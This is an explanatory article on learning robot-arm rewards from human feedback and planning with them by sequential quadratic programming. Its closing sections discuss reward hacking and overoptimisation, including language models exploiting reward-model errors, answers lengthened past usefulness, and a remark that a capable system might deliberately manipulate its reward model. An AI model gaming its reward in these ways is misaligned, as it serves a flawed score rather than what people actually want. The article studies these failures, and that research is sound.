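That estimate requires images, so a planner using Robometer would also have to predict what the camera would see. Mehta and Losey's networks can score a planned path directly from the joint positions. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues mostly used Robometer to train policies. In one test on a real arm, reinforcement learning with Robometer's rewards raised the success rate from 20% to 85% in about 40 minutes.

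Robometer is also not trained to score the cup's route, which the coffee drinker cares about. In the successful recordings it was trained on, the progress label rises steadily from 0 to 1 whatever route the robot took. If the instruction says only to bring the cup to the goal, a route over the laptop would probably score about as well as the detour. The owner would have to mention the laptop in the instruction, whereas Mehta and Losey's method can learn that preference from a push on the arm.

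### Do the general-purpose models report uncertainty?

Robometer is a single model, so it has no members that could disagree. Internally, it represents progress as a probability distribution over ten intervals between 0 and 1, but outputs only the average. If half the probability is near 0.1 and half near 0.9, the output is 0.5, the same as if all the probability were near 0.5. Its predicted probability of success reflects some uncertainty, but doesn't show whether that uncertainty comes from a lack of training data or from an outcome that is hard to judge.

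Liang, Lin and colleagues tested Robometer and 26 other evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. Robometer detected 87% of the moments when the task advanced but only 26% of those when it went backwards. It detected more than half of the setbacks in which the robot achieved something and then lost it. The rewound training videos may explain part of the weakness. According to the survey, a real setback, such as a dropped object, looks nothing like a video in reverse.

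The researchers also tested views that hid the decisive part of the scene. Nearly every evaluator they compared did worse on these views, and none had a way to report that a view showed too little for a judgment.

Some recent reward models include a measure of confidence. The model in *RARM* (2026) tracks the robot's progress along a single successful demonstration and gives a reward only when it is confident that the robot has moved forward, which led to fewer rewards for progress that had not happened. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a model whose output can also be interpreted probabilistically, which gives a measure of confidence when, for example, something blocks the camera's view. These measures concern whether the images support the score, not whether the feedback is enough to determine what the owner wants.

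## How is a learned reward turned into a trajectory under constraints?

After training, the robot has three networks that can score any position of the arm, but it still has no path to follow. A planner finds one by choosing all the states of a trajectory together. Mehta and Losey state the problem as

maximise R₁(x) + R₂(x) + R₃(x)

subject to s₀ = start and s_H = goal

where R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the totals that the three networks give to trajectory x. Adding the totals selects the same trajectory as averaging them, because dividing every sum by three leaves the order unchanged. If nobody knows the goal position, or the task has none, the planner drops the second condition and the path can end anywhere.

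For an arm with seven joints and a trajectory of fifty states, x is a list of 350 joint positions. Fixing the first and last states leaves 336 for the planner to choose. The planner cannot change the positions of objects such as the laptop.

A constraint is stricter than a low reward. The planner can pass through a low-reward state if that raises the trajectory's total reward, but it has to reach the goal even when missing it would give a higher total.

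### Five heights and a speed limit

The reward scores each state separately and adds up the scores, so it doesn't link one state to the next. Fixing the start and end states doesn't link them either. Without another constraint, the best plan would move the arm straight to its highest-scoring position, hold it there, and jump to the goal in the last step.

For example, suppose a trajectory has five states, and let y be the cup's height above its resting place, in units of 10 cm. The cup starts and ends at 0, and each state's reward is −(y − 1)², so the best height is 1. The planner sets the three heights in between to 1, so their rewards total 0, but the cup then has to rise 10 cm in the first step and drop 10 cm in the last.

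Now suppose the height can change by at most 0.5 per step. The first and third interior heights can't exceed 0.5, because each is one step from a fixed end at 0. The best plan is 0.5, 1, 0.5, and the interior total falls to −0.25 + 0 − 0.25 = −0.5.

| Largest step | Interior heights | Interior total |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6, 1, 0.6 | −0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 0.5 | −0.5 |
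| 0.4 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 | −0.76 |

For a limit d between 0.5 and 1, the interior total is −2(1 − d)². Its slope is 4(1 − d), which is 2 at d = 0.5, so loosening the limit from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the total by about 0.02. The slope falls as the limit loosens and reaches zero at d = 1, where the limit no longer affects the plan.

Solvers compute a rate like this, called a multiplier, for each constraint. All four steps in the plan are exactly 0.5 long, but only the first and last have a multiplier of 1. The middle two have multipliers of 0 because the middle state is already at the best height, so a longer step to reach it would not increase the reward. An engineer can use the multipliers to see which limits reduce the reward most. However, they measure changes in the learned reward, so they can be misleading if the reward model is wrong.

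### How sequential quadratic programming works

The reward in the example is simple enough to maximise by hand, but Mehta and Losey's is the sum of three neural networks over dozens of states. They maximise it with sequential quadratic programming (SQP), although their method would work with other constrained optimisers. SQP replaces a hard problem with a series of easier ones called quadratic programs, which have a quadratic objective and linear constraints. *Learning to Represent Surroundings, Anticipate Motion and Take Informed Actions in Unstructured Environments*, a 2024 robotics text, notes that solvers can find the best solution to a quadratic program efficiently.

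Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, describes the procedure in detail. Applied to a robot arm, it goes like this:

1. Guess a trajectory, for example a straight line from the start to the goal.
2. Calculate the slope and curvature of the total reward at the guess, and build a quadratic function with the same value, slope and curvature.
3. Replace each constraint with a linear approximation around the guess.
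4. Solve the resulting quadratic program. The solution is a step, meaning a change to all the free joint positions at once.
5. Take the step, or part of it, and repeat from step 2 with the new trajectory.

The five-heights problem needs only one round. If the guess is 0 everywhere, the reward of each interior state has slope 2 and curvature −2, so the quadratic model is −1 + 2p − p², where p is the change in height. This equals −(p − 1)², which is the reward itself. The speed limits are already linear, so the approximation has no error and the first step gives 0.5, 1, 0.5.

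A neural network needs more rounds because the quadratic model is accurate only near the guess. Suppose the planner has to choose just one number, the cup's sideways position x as it passes a laptop at x = 0. The reward is

r(x) = −(x² − 1)² + 0.2x

which has one peak on each side of the laptop. If the guess is −0.8, SQP proceeds as follows.

| Position | Reward | Slope | Curvature | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
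| −0.800 | −0.290 | −0.95 | −3.7 | −0.259 |
| −1.059 | −0.226 | 0.71 | −9.5 | +0.075 |
| −0.983 | −0.198 | 0.07 | −7.6 | +0.009 |
| −0.974 | −0.197 | 0.00 | −7.4 | 0 |

Each step is the negative of the slope divided by the curvature. The first step overshoots the peak, the second corrects most of the error, and the third removes nearly all of the rest.

Far from a peak, a full step can make the plan worse. It can also break a constraint, because the linear version only approximates a curved limit. Lee therefore includes a line search. For a planner that maximises reward, the program would compare trajectories on the reward minus a penalty for broken constraints. If the full step doesn't improve this score enough, the program tries a smaller one, for instance half as long. Another approach is to cap the step length and adjust the cap according to how well the quadratic model predicted the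 last improvement.

The curvature can also send a step in the wrong direction. A guess that passes directly over the laptop starts at x = 0, where the slope is 0.2 and the curvature is +4, so the quadratic model opens upwards and has no highest point. The step formula gives −0.05, which leads to the lowest point between the two peaks. *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Perspective on Optimal Control* (2026) calls it critical that each step improves the objective. Solvers can ensure this by replacing the measured curvature with a negative one. With −4 in place of +4, the step becomes +0.05, towards higher reward.

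### Why the planner can miss the best route

In the worked example, the search ended at x = −0.974 with a reward of −0.197. The peak on the other side of the laptop, at about x = 1.024, has a reward of 0.202. SQP did not find it because the reward first decreases along every path from the left peak to the right one. The trajectory SQP found is a local optimum, meaning it is better than everything near it but not the best overall.

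The sum of three neural networks over fifty states can have many local optima, and the solver cannot determine whether a better one exists than the one it finds. *Improving Trajectory Optimization using a Roadmap Framework* (2018) reports that numerical trajectory optimisation often gets stuck in poor local optima. Schulman, Lee and colleagues developed TrajOpt, a widely used planner of this kind. In *Finding Locally Optimal, Collision-Free Trajectories with Sequential Convex Optimization*, they likewise write that a planner starting from a bad trajectory "hopes" to converge to a good one. They still consider the approach attractive for robots with many joints because computing time grows only moderately with the number of joints.

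SQP also assumes that the reward's slope and curvature change continuously, but the leaky rectified linear units in Mehta and Losey's networks produce straight pieces joined at kinks, where the slope jumps. Within each piece, only the final tanh bends the score, so the curvature at one point is of little use for predicting the reward further away. Quasi-Newton methods, which Lee lists as a common alternative to exact curvature, estimate the curvature from how the slope changed between earlier guesses. This can smooth over some of the kinks.

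The tanh also flattens very high and very low scores. Its slope is 1 at an input of 0 but only about 0.0013 at an input of −4. If all three networks score a stretch of the guess close to −1, the slope there is almost zero. The solver could then stop with that stretch still in the plan, because a near-zero slope is one of its tests for an optimum.

A better initial guess helps with all of this. The slides for *cuRobo*, a University of Washington robotics lecture, recommend starting from a collision-free path found by a rapidly exploring random tree, which grows branches from the start in random directions until one reaches the goal. A planner can also run SQP from several guesses, such as one on each side of the laptop, and keep the result with the highest total. This makes a bad local optimum less likely but can't rule one out.

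Local optima also make it harder to judge a learned reward by the planner's regret. In the one-number example, the planner's regret is about 0.4 even though it has the true reward. Regret therefore combines mistakes in the learned reward with failures of the search. In a simulation, where the ideal trajectory is available, researchers could separate the two by scoring that trajectory with the learned reward. If it scores higher than the planner's choice, the search missed it. Mehta and Losey report only the combined regret.

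### How workspace, speed and collision limits enter

Physical limits become constraints in the planning problem. A joint's range is a linear constraint that sets an upper and a lower bound on its position in every state. A speed limit bounds the change between neighbouring states. For example, if states are 0.1 seconds apart and the hand's limit is 0.5 metres per second, the hand can move at most 5 cm per step. A speed limit is linear for a joint but not for the hand, because the hand's position depends on all the joint angles through sines and cosines. SQP therefore has to approximate the hand's limits again in each round.

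Collision constraints are harder to express. *Provably Safe Trajectory Optimization in the Presence of Uncertain Convex Obstacles* (2020) describes the usual condition that the signed distance between the robot and each obstacle stays above a safety margin in every state. Signed distance is the ordinary distance when the two are apart. When they overlap, it is negative and its magnitude is the depth of the overlap, which the solver can use to determine how far to move a colliding state.

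Pries, Ryll and colleagues (2026) explain in *ADMM-based Continuous Trajectory Optimization in Graphs of Convex Sets* that TrajOpt makes this condition linear by using a flat plane to separate the robot from the obstacle. Suppose the hand is 12 cm from a box and the margin is 10 cm. In the next step, the hand may move at most 2 cm towards the box but any distance parallel to its nearest face. In the following round, the solver finds the nearest points again and places a new plane.

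The plane also shows why obstacles create local optima. If the guess passes to the left of a tall box, each plane keeps the hand on the left, and small steps can't move the trajectory through the box to a better route on the right.

The condition applies only to the states in the trajectory, so with steps of up to 5 cm, a fingertip could pass through a thin screen between one state and the next without violating it. A margin of more than 2.5 cm, half the longest step, prevents this for a single point moving in a straight line between states, because a point that crossed the screen would be within 2.5 cm of it at the start or end of the step.

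Sometimes the linear constraints contradict each other even though the original problem has a solution. According to *The Trajectory Bundle Method* (2025), many solvers avoid this by turning the constraints into penalties, so that every round has a solution. TrajOpt does this too, which improves its results when the initial guess breaks a constraint. However, if the penalty is too weak, the final plan can still violate a constraint slightly. Lee's stopping test therefore requires the remaining violations to be small, and a robot can repeat that check before it moves.

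The planner could also limit motor torque. A speed limit can be checked from positions and times alone, but torque also depends on the weight of the arm and its load, so the planner would need a rough estimate of the cup's weight.

These limits describe what the arm can do without damage, and they don't replace the owner's preferences. A collision limit stops the arm from hitting the laptop but allows it to carry coffee 20 cm above the keyboard. Only the learned reward discourages that, unless the designer has added a constraint against it.

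### Planning once, replanning and reinforcement learning

Mehta and Losey's robot plans one trajectory for each attempt and then follows it. If the owner pushes the arm, the controller lets the owner guide it, but the robot doesn't plan again until the next attempt.

A robot can also plan more often. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced FERL, which updates its reward and replans as soon as a person corrects the arm. Model predictive control replans at every step. The robot carries out only the first step of each plan, measures where it is, and plans again from there.

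In the example with five heights, suppose somebody knocks the cup during the first step, so that it reaches 0.2 instead of 0.5. Under the old plan, the next height is 1, which would take a step of 0.8 and break the speed limit. Replanning from 0.2 gives heights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0 instead. Replanning also helps if the laptop moves or the arm doesn't respond exactly as predicted.

Replanning at every step takes more computing time. A fifty-state trajectory requires about fifty searches instead of one, and each has to finish before the next step is due. Engineers often look only a few steps ahead to save time, but this can go wrong when the goal is fixed. A planner that looks one step ahead would raise the cup to 0.5, then to 1, and leave it there because that height scores best. With one step left, it could lower the cup only to 0.5 and would miss the goal.

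Reinforcement learning moves the computation into training, so the trained policy can produce each action almost immediately. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) used it to teach a 220-gram drone to fly continuous vertical loops. One person watched pairs of 1.25-second simulated clips and chose the better clip in each pair. An ensemble of five reward networks learned from 1,000 of these choices while the policy trained in a simulator.

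Training ran for 30 million simulated steps, which would take about a week of continuous flight at the real drone's rate of 50 commands per second. The whole process, including the labelling, took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The policy then flew the loops on the real drone without further training. The researchers also taught it a vertical figure of eight from human choices alone.

To compare methods, the researchers simulated choices using a hand-written reward and scored the policies with that same reward. Their method averaged 382 points over three runs (standard deviation 81), and a simpler method for learning from preferences averaged 239 (standard deviation 158). A policy trained directly on the hand-written reward averaged 432 (standard deviation 191). The results varied so much between runs that three runs per method are too few to establish the size of the differences.

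The hand-written reward was also an imperfect measure of good flying. Excluding ties, it agreed with only 60.7% of the choices made by the person who designed it. This is a good reason to learn the reward from people, but the evidence comes from one person judging one manoeuvre.

Unlike Mehta and Losey's planner, Merk and colleagues' policy is rewarded during training with the ensemble's average score plus a random bonus that tends to be larger where the networks disagree. If the five scores for a state have a standard deviation of 0.25, the bonus averages about 0.2. The policy therefore explores states where the reward is uncertain, and the human's later choices can correct the networks there. A crash in a simulator does no harm, but a robot arm next to a person should favour motions on which its reward models disagree only if there is a good reason.

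| | Plan once per attempt | Replan at every step | Train a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | One search before the motion | A search during every step | Long training, then very little per step |
| Trial and error | None | None | Many attempts, simulated or real |
| Model of the robot's motion | Needed | Needed, but new measurements correct some errors | A simulator or attempts on the real robot |
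| After the reward changes | Search again | Use the new reward in the next search | Train again |

Reinforcement learning can still require a model. The drone's simulator, for example, included detailed equations for its motors and aerodynamic forces. But a policy can learn from the results of its attempts, whereas SQP requires information about how the reward and constraints change when the plan changes slightly. For a slow-moving arm, this is easy to calculate from its joint positions. It would be harder if the arm had to push or drop things, because a small change in the plan could then lead to a very different outcome.

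Planning suits Mehta and Losey's setting because the reward changes after every input from the owner. Each change requires only a new search, while a policy would need more training.

### How well did the method work with simulated people?

The experiment with 15 simulated people compared eleven algorithms. Besides the seven versions of Mehta and Losey's method and the feature-based method of Jeon and colleagues, there were three that learned without features:

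| Method | How it produces behaviour | Inputs from each simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Trains a policy to copy the person, without a reward | 6 demonstrations |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) | Infers a reward by comparing its own attempts with the person's, and trains a policy on it | 6 demonstrations |
| A method designed for Atari games | Copies demonstrations, then learns a reward from rankings and trains a policy on it | 2 demonstrations, 4 rankings |

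Mehta and Losey's method had significantly lower regret than all three methods it was compared with when it received two inputs of each type, but it did worse than behaviour cloning when it received only six demonstrations. In these tests, learning a reward and planning with it therefore did better than copying the person only when the robot could also learn from other kinds of feedback.

The Atari method provides the closest comparison between planning and reinforcement learning. It had higher regret than the version of Mehta and Losey's method that also learned from demonstrations and rankings, which Mehta and Losey attribute to the small amount of data. But the two methods also train their rewards differently, and one received three demonstrations and three rankings while the other received two and four. Comparing planning with reinforcement learning directly would require giving both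 the same learned reward.

### The study with 15 participants

Mehta and Losey then asked 15 people to teach a real seven-joint arm. Five taught it to carry a cup close to the table, five to keep away from the person, and five to scoop with a cup and pour at the goal. Each participant taught their task from scratch with each of four algorithms, in an order that varied between participants. These were Mehta and Losey's method and the three that learned without features in the simulation. Each algorithm received six inputs.

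Mehta and Losey's method had significantly lower regret than AIRL and the Atari method on all three tasks. It significantly beat behaviour cloning only on the task of keeping away from the person. Each task had five people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference on the other two.

The participants also rated each algorithm on a seven-point scale. They thought Mehta and Losey's method had learned the task better than the other three. They were more willing to use it again than AIRL or the Atari method, but not significantly more than behaviour cloning. They didn't find it significantly easier to teach, and they showed no clear preference for giving several types of feedback over repeating one.

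Mehta and Losey point out that speed may have influenced these ratings, because behaviour cloning was about as quick as their method and the two methods that used reinforcement learning were slower. Speed could explain why participants were less willing to use the slower methods again, but not why they thought behaviour cloning had learned less.

The goal condition could account for some of the lower regret. Participants marked their goal before each interaction and moved it between interactions to vary their inputs. A planner that receives the marked goal as a fixed end will arrive there even if its reward model has learned nothing about the goal, whereas a policy trained on six inputs has to learn how to get there. Mehta and Losey observe that their robot consistently reached the goal region while the others moved erratically, but the study doesn't separate the effect of the better reward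 from that of the fixed end. This may not matter to someone who just wants a working robot, because stating a known goal directly is one of the advantages of planning.

### What happens when features are missing?

The comparison with Coactive and FERL tests the learned reward more directly, because all three methods build a reward from similar corrections. The distance to the goal mattered in all three of its tasks, along with one other feature in each: the height above the table, the distance from the laptop or the angle of the cup.

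With both features known, Mehta and Losey's method had no advantage, and it did worse than Coactive and FERL on the cup task. Its networks received the two features as inputs but still had to use the feedback to learn that they mattered more than the rest of the state, while Coactive and FERL considered only those features.

When the second feature was missing, Coactive attributed every correction to the distance from the goal, and Mehta and Losey's method had the lowest regret on the laptop and cup tasks. When no features were known, Mehta and Losey's method had significantly lower regret than both alternatives on all three tasks.

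FERL's weak results in this test contrast with those in the paper that introduced it. FERL learns a missing feature from traces, in which a person moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from the laptop, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it outwards until it is far enough away. FERL then trains a network whose output falls along each trace, and adds that output to its list of features.

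Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues compared FERL with a neural reward trained on demonstrations. Each method was given two features and had to learn a third, FERL from ten traces and the neural reward from ten demonstrations. They then used TrajOpt to plan between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions. FERL's trajectories scored better on the true reward. Its learned reward was also more accurate across 10,000 random states within the arm's reach, many of them far from the training data.

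The two papers tested different neural rewards. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues' network learned only from demonstrations, whereas Mehta and Losey's learned mostly from corrections, each made in response to the robot's latest plan. The traces also differed. In the FERL paper, an expert varied their starting points and directions, and the method works best when the traces cover the space well. Each team also ran the competing method itself and may have tuned its own method more carefully. The results are compatible if corrections are what make a neural reward competitive, but neither paper tested that directly.

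### What the planner does with disagreement

The average score that the planner maximises can hide any amount of disagreement. Suppose three reward models for the five-heights problem place the best height at 0, 1 and 2. Their scores for a state add up to

−y² − (y − 1)² − (y − 2)² = −3(y − 1)² − 2

If all three models placed the best height at 1, the sum would be −3(y − 1)². Their disagreement only adds the constant −2, which does not change the best height. With steps of at most 0.5, the planner chooses 0.5, 1, 0.5 in both cases. The resulting path does not show that planning with one model alone would have kept the cup on the table, while planning with another would have lifted it as high as possible.

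For neural networks, disagreement usually changes the sum in ways that affect the plan, but the planner still doesn't penalize it. A trajectory with totals of 9, 9 and −3 beats one with totals of 4, 5 and 4, because the first sums to 15 and the second to 13.

Mehta and Losey did not test whether the ensemble makes the plans better or safer. All seven versions of their method used three networks, and they did not compare these with a one-network version. Averaging three networks could reduce random errors, as it does in other uses of neural networks, but we can't tell from their results how much of the low regret came from averaging. They measured regret and the participants' opinions, but not how often the arm came too close to a person or an object.

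Mehta and Losey leave safety limits to the designer. A designer who knows in advance what the robot should never learn, such as swinging towards the person or running into the table, can add limits on workspace and speed to the planning problem. They say that without those limits they can't guarantee the robot will learn behaviour that is safe around people. Even with them, the arm may pass slowly over the laptop if the average score is highest there, since doing so breaks neither limit.

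## How does a planner exploit errors in a learned reward?

Researchers call it reward exploitation, reward hacking or overoptimisation when a trajectory gets the highest score only because the reward model is wrong about it. This can happen in several ways, even in the simple scene with the cup and the laptop.

### Choosing the highest score favours lucky errors

Suppose the planner compares ten detours that the owner would like equally. The reward model is right on average, but each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The detour with the highest score is the one with the highest error, and its score is on average 1.54 points too high. With 100 detours, the average excess is 2.51 points, and with 1,000 it is 3.24.

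This is known as the optimizer's curse, a term that *Valuing Winners* (2026) traces to Smith and Winkler (2006). *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the same bias without the bell curve, using Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of the highest score is at least as large as the highest of the average scores. The size of the bias depends on how independent the errors are. Two detours a millimetre apart have almost the same error, so a thousand near-copies may inflate the highest score no more than a handful of distinct routes would.

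The robot loses nothing if all the detours really are equally good. If they differ, part of the search goes into finding errors instead of better routes. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the case where true rewards and errors both follow bell curves and are independent. On average, the share of a plan's lead that is real equals

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of error)

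If the standard deviation is 2 points for true rewards and 1 point for errors, true rewards account for 4/5 of the variance in scores, so a plan that scores 5 points above average is about 4 points better than average. Under these assumptions, a higher score still means a better plan on average, so selecting the highest-scoring plan makes the planner overestimate that plan's reward but doesn't make the chosen plan worse.

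That changes if errors are larger for bad plans than for good ones. Suppose ten detours near the demonstrations are worth 3 points each, with errors of 0.1, and a thousand routes over the laptop are worth 1 point each, with errors of 1. The highest estimated score will average about 3.15 among the detours and about 4.24 among the routes over the laptop. The planner will almost always carry the coffee over the laptop, even though no individual estimate is biased in favour of those routes.

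Reward models for text also give different scores to equally good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for the name of a winner at Wimbledon 2019. One widely used reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who both won titles that year. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, who did not. The paper argues that such differences are worse than random noise because a language model can learn to exploit their patterns during training. It proposes grouping similar scores and treating the answers in each group as ties, and reports less reward hacking as a result.

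### Plans far from anything the owner showed

Mehta and Losey's networks learn mostly from small deformations of the owner's trajectories, which leave the score undetermined elsewhere on the table. A planner doesn't have to stay near those trajectories. With fifty states and at most 5 cm per step, a path between two points 60 cm apart can stray about 1.2 metres to the side, more than enough to reach any part of an ordinary table.

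Suppose the owner's detour passes through ten states that score 0.3 each, for a total of 3. The owner never moved the arm on the far side of the table, and the three networks score each state there 0.9, 0.6 and −0.3. The average is 0.4, so a ten-state path through that area scores 4. The planner uses only the average, so it chooses this path over the detour, even though no feedback supports the score and the path may pass over the owner's papers.

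A network of leaky rectified linear units is piecewise linear, so if the planner keeps moving in one direction, the value before the final tanh eventually changes linearly. If that value rises, the tanh caps the score at 1, which is still higher than the owner's own trajectory is likely to score. If it falls, the planner avoids that direction. Wrongly low scores can make the robot miss a good route, but the planner needs to find only one area with wrongly high scores to send the robot down a bad one.

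Gao and colleagues describe the same problem in language models. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model can learn to always score longer answers higher. A language model trained on that reward will then keep lengthening its answers past the point where that helps. The researchers had seen this in other experiments.

### Following the slope into a mistake

Sequential quadratic programming follows the slope of the score, which makes the search efficient but can also lead it to adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ only slightly from ordinary ones but that a network badly misjudges. Gao and colleagues cite work that found such inputs in all kinds of neural networks.

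Following the slope is so effective because it makes many small gains add up. A fifty-state plan for a seven-joint arm has 336 free joint positions. Suppose the total score changes by 1 point per radian in each of them, entirely because of errors in the learned reward. If the planner shifts every position by 0.01 radians, about 0.6 degrees, in whichever direction raises the score, the total rises by 3.36 points. If it picked each direction at random, the total would typically change by only about 0.18 points, because most of the changes would cancel out.

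The 3.36-point gain is larger than the 2-point gap between the detour and the straight route, even though the cup would move by a few centimetres at most. This change may be harmless by itself, but it is dangerous because it makes a bad route score higher than a good one.

Best-of-n sampling is less exposed to this because it can pick only from outputs that the original model produces. Real slopes also reflect what the owner wants, not just errors, and averaging three networks cancels some of the errors if they point in different directions. Mehta and Losey did not test for adversarial plans. Their networks are small and score a few joint and object positions at a time, so the effect could be weaker than in image recognition, where an input has many thousands of numbers to adjust.

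### A reward based on the wrong feature

Suppose the laptop is on the left during every lesson, and the owner always moves the cup past it on the right. A reward based on the cup's distance from the laptop and a reward based on how far right the cup is both fit every comparison. If someone later moves the laptop to the right side of the table, a planner using the second reward moves the cup over the laptop. This is called causal confusion, because the reward depends on something that only accompanied what the owner cared about.

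*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studied this in simulation. A two-jointed arm had to reach a target in one task, and a robot had to feed a person with a spoon or scratch an itch on a person's arm in the others. The researchers used each task's predefined true reward to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories. They trained a reward network on these labels, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

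| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new pairs | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

These failures came from the learned reward, not from a poor search. On the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 under that reward, while the far better policy trained on the true reward scored only 3.4. The higher-scoring policy made the arm fold up and spin very fast. Good trajectories in the training data had been slightly faster on average, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed, and spinning earned a large total bonus.

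In the feeding task, almost every training trajectory approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to use the signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions, when it should have used the distance. The two give the same ranking in front of the face, but behind it the distance grows again while the signed difference keeps moving in the rewarded direction. The robot therefore tried to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

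More comparisons raised success on the feeding task from 6% with 780 comparisons to 60% with 52,326, but success on the scratching task never exceeded about 1%. A larger network could make the learned reward worse. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned rewards and the true one, where 0 means that the two are equivalent. A larger network's reward was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the training behaviour (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the behaviour of the resulting policies (0.707 against 0.598).

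Missing information also caused failures. In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward worked well, hiding the food from the reward model cut the success rate from 97% to 4%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth, but it spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so that information was necessary only for learning the reward. A reward model for the coffee cup could fail in the same way if its inputs don't show whether the coffee has spilled.

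Learned rewards don't always fail like this. In a running task where the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which the network could observe directly, the learned reward was roughly right with at least 7,140 comparisons. But the reward network in Tien and colleagues' experiments was built much like one of Mehta and Losey's, and it had far more data than an owner could provide. The main difference is that Tien and colleagues trained policies with no fixed destination. A planner whose path had to end at the mouth could not have finished behind the person's head, but it could still have spilled the food on the way.

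### What a fixed start and goal leave open

Mehta and Losey's planning problem fixes only the first and last states, so everything in between depends on the learned reward. It also sums the reward over a fixed number of states, so the planner can choose how long the cup stays in each place. Both features could let a planner exploit errors in the learned reward, although Mehta and Losey don't report that theirs did.

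One gap in the reward is that it lets the planner rush the cup through places where the reward is low. In the first example of the cup and the laptop, the detour earned 3 points. The straight route earned 0.5 in eight states and −1.5 in the two above the laptop, for a total of 1. If the arm crosses the laptop twice as fast, only one state lies above it, and the total becomes 4.5 − 1.5 = 3. If the arm swings the coffee across so fast that no state lies above the laptop, the straight route avoids the penalty and earns 5, more than the detour.

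This would happen even if the networks had perfectly learned the owner's reward for every state, because a state's reward doesn't measure what happens between states.

The cup can also linger where the reward is high. Suppose the networks overrate one position by 0.4 points. A plan that passes through it once gains 0.4 points by mistake, but a plan that stops the arm there for thirty of its fifty states gains 12, so a small error at one position can become the main reason for choosing a plan. A person would see the robot pause for three seconds in an odd place and then hurry to the goal.

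### How far can a search go before true reward falls?

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how true reward changes as a search gets more extensive. Asking people to judge enough outputs would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of a human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised a language model's answers against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

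The learned score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model, and set the gold score of that original model to 0. Two simple curves then fit the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α determines how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β determines how strongly it bends down later.

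The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β exp(α/β − 1).

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5 (6.25 nats). Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 candidate answers. More candidates would raise the learned score but lower the gold score. If a better reward model had the same α but half the β, the gold score would peak at 25 nats and would be twice as high, at 2.5.

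Gao and colleagues chose the curve for best-of-n sampling using data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it still predicted the gold scores well when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also gave better results, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence for a language model with 6 billion weights as for one with 1.2 billion.

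Results vary a lot between questions, which the averages don't show. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest learned score among ten candidates was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the learned reward and 0.48 on the gold one. With 100 candidates, the top answer was about a tornado and scored 0.90 on the learned reward but −0.34 on the gold one. With 30,000, it was about a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

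Selection among normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the search moves away from the training data, to where the reward model no longer tracks quality. They also warn that their curves may not hold for a system that can deliberately manipulate its reward model. They thought the GPT-3 models in their experiments were too weak to do this.

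No comparable curve exists for the cup because Mehta and Losey didn't vary how much their planner searched. Their results therefore can't show whether a shorter search would have lowered regret.

### Later work on the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the reinforcement-learning curve on methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It measured true reward as the share of comparisons the model's answers won, with GPT-4 as the judge. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, fitted about equally well. The evidence therefore seems stronger for the rise and fall in true reward than for the exact formula.

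Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They argue that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the search may use. While K is small, extra search helps. Once K exceeds about log M, the comparisons can't support any further gain.

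Their explanation returns to the selection problem. In their model, each possible answer's true reward is drawn independently from a bell curve, and M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers. Even if the true rewards of those answers were known exactly, the gain from picking the best one would grow only as the square root of the logarithm of the number covered. A lucky draw of candidates helps here because the luck is in their true reward, not in the error.

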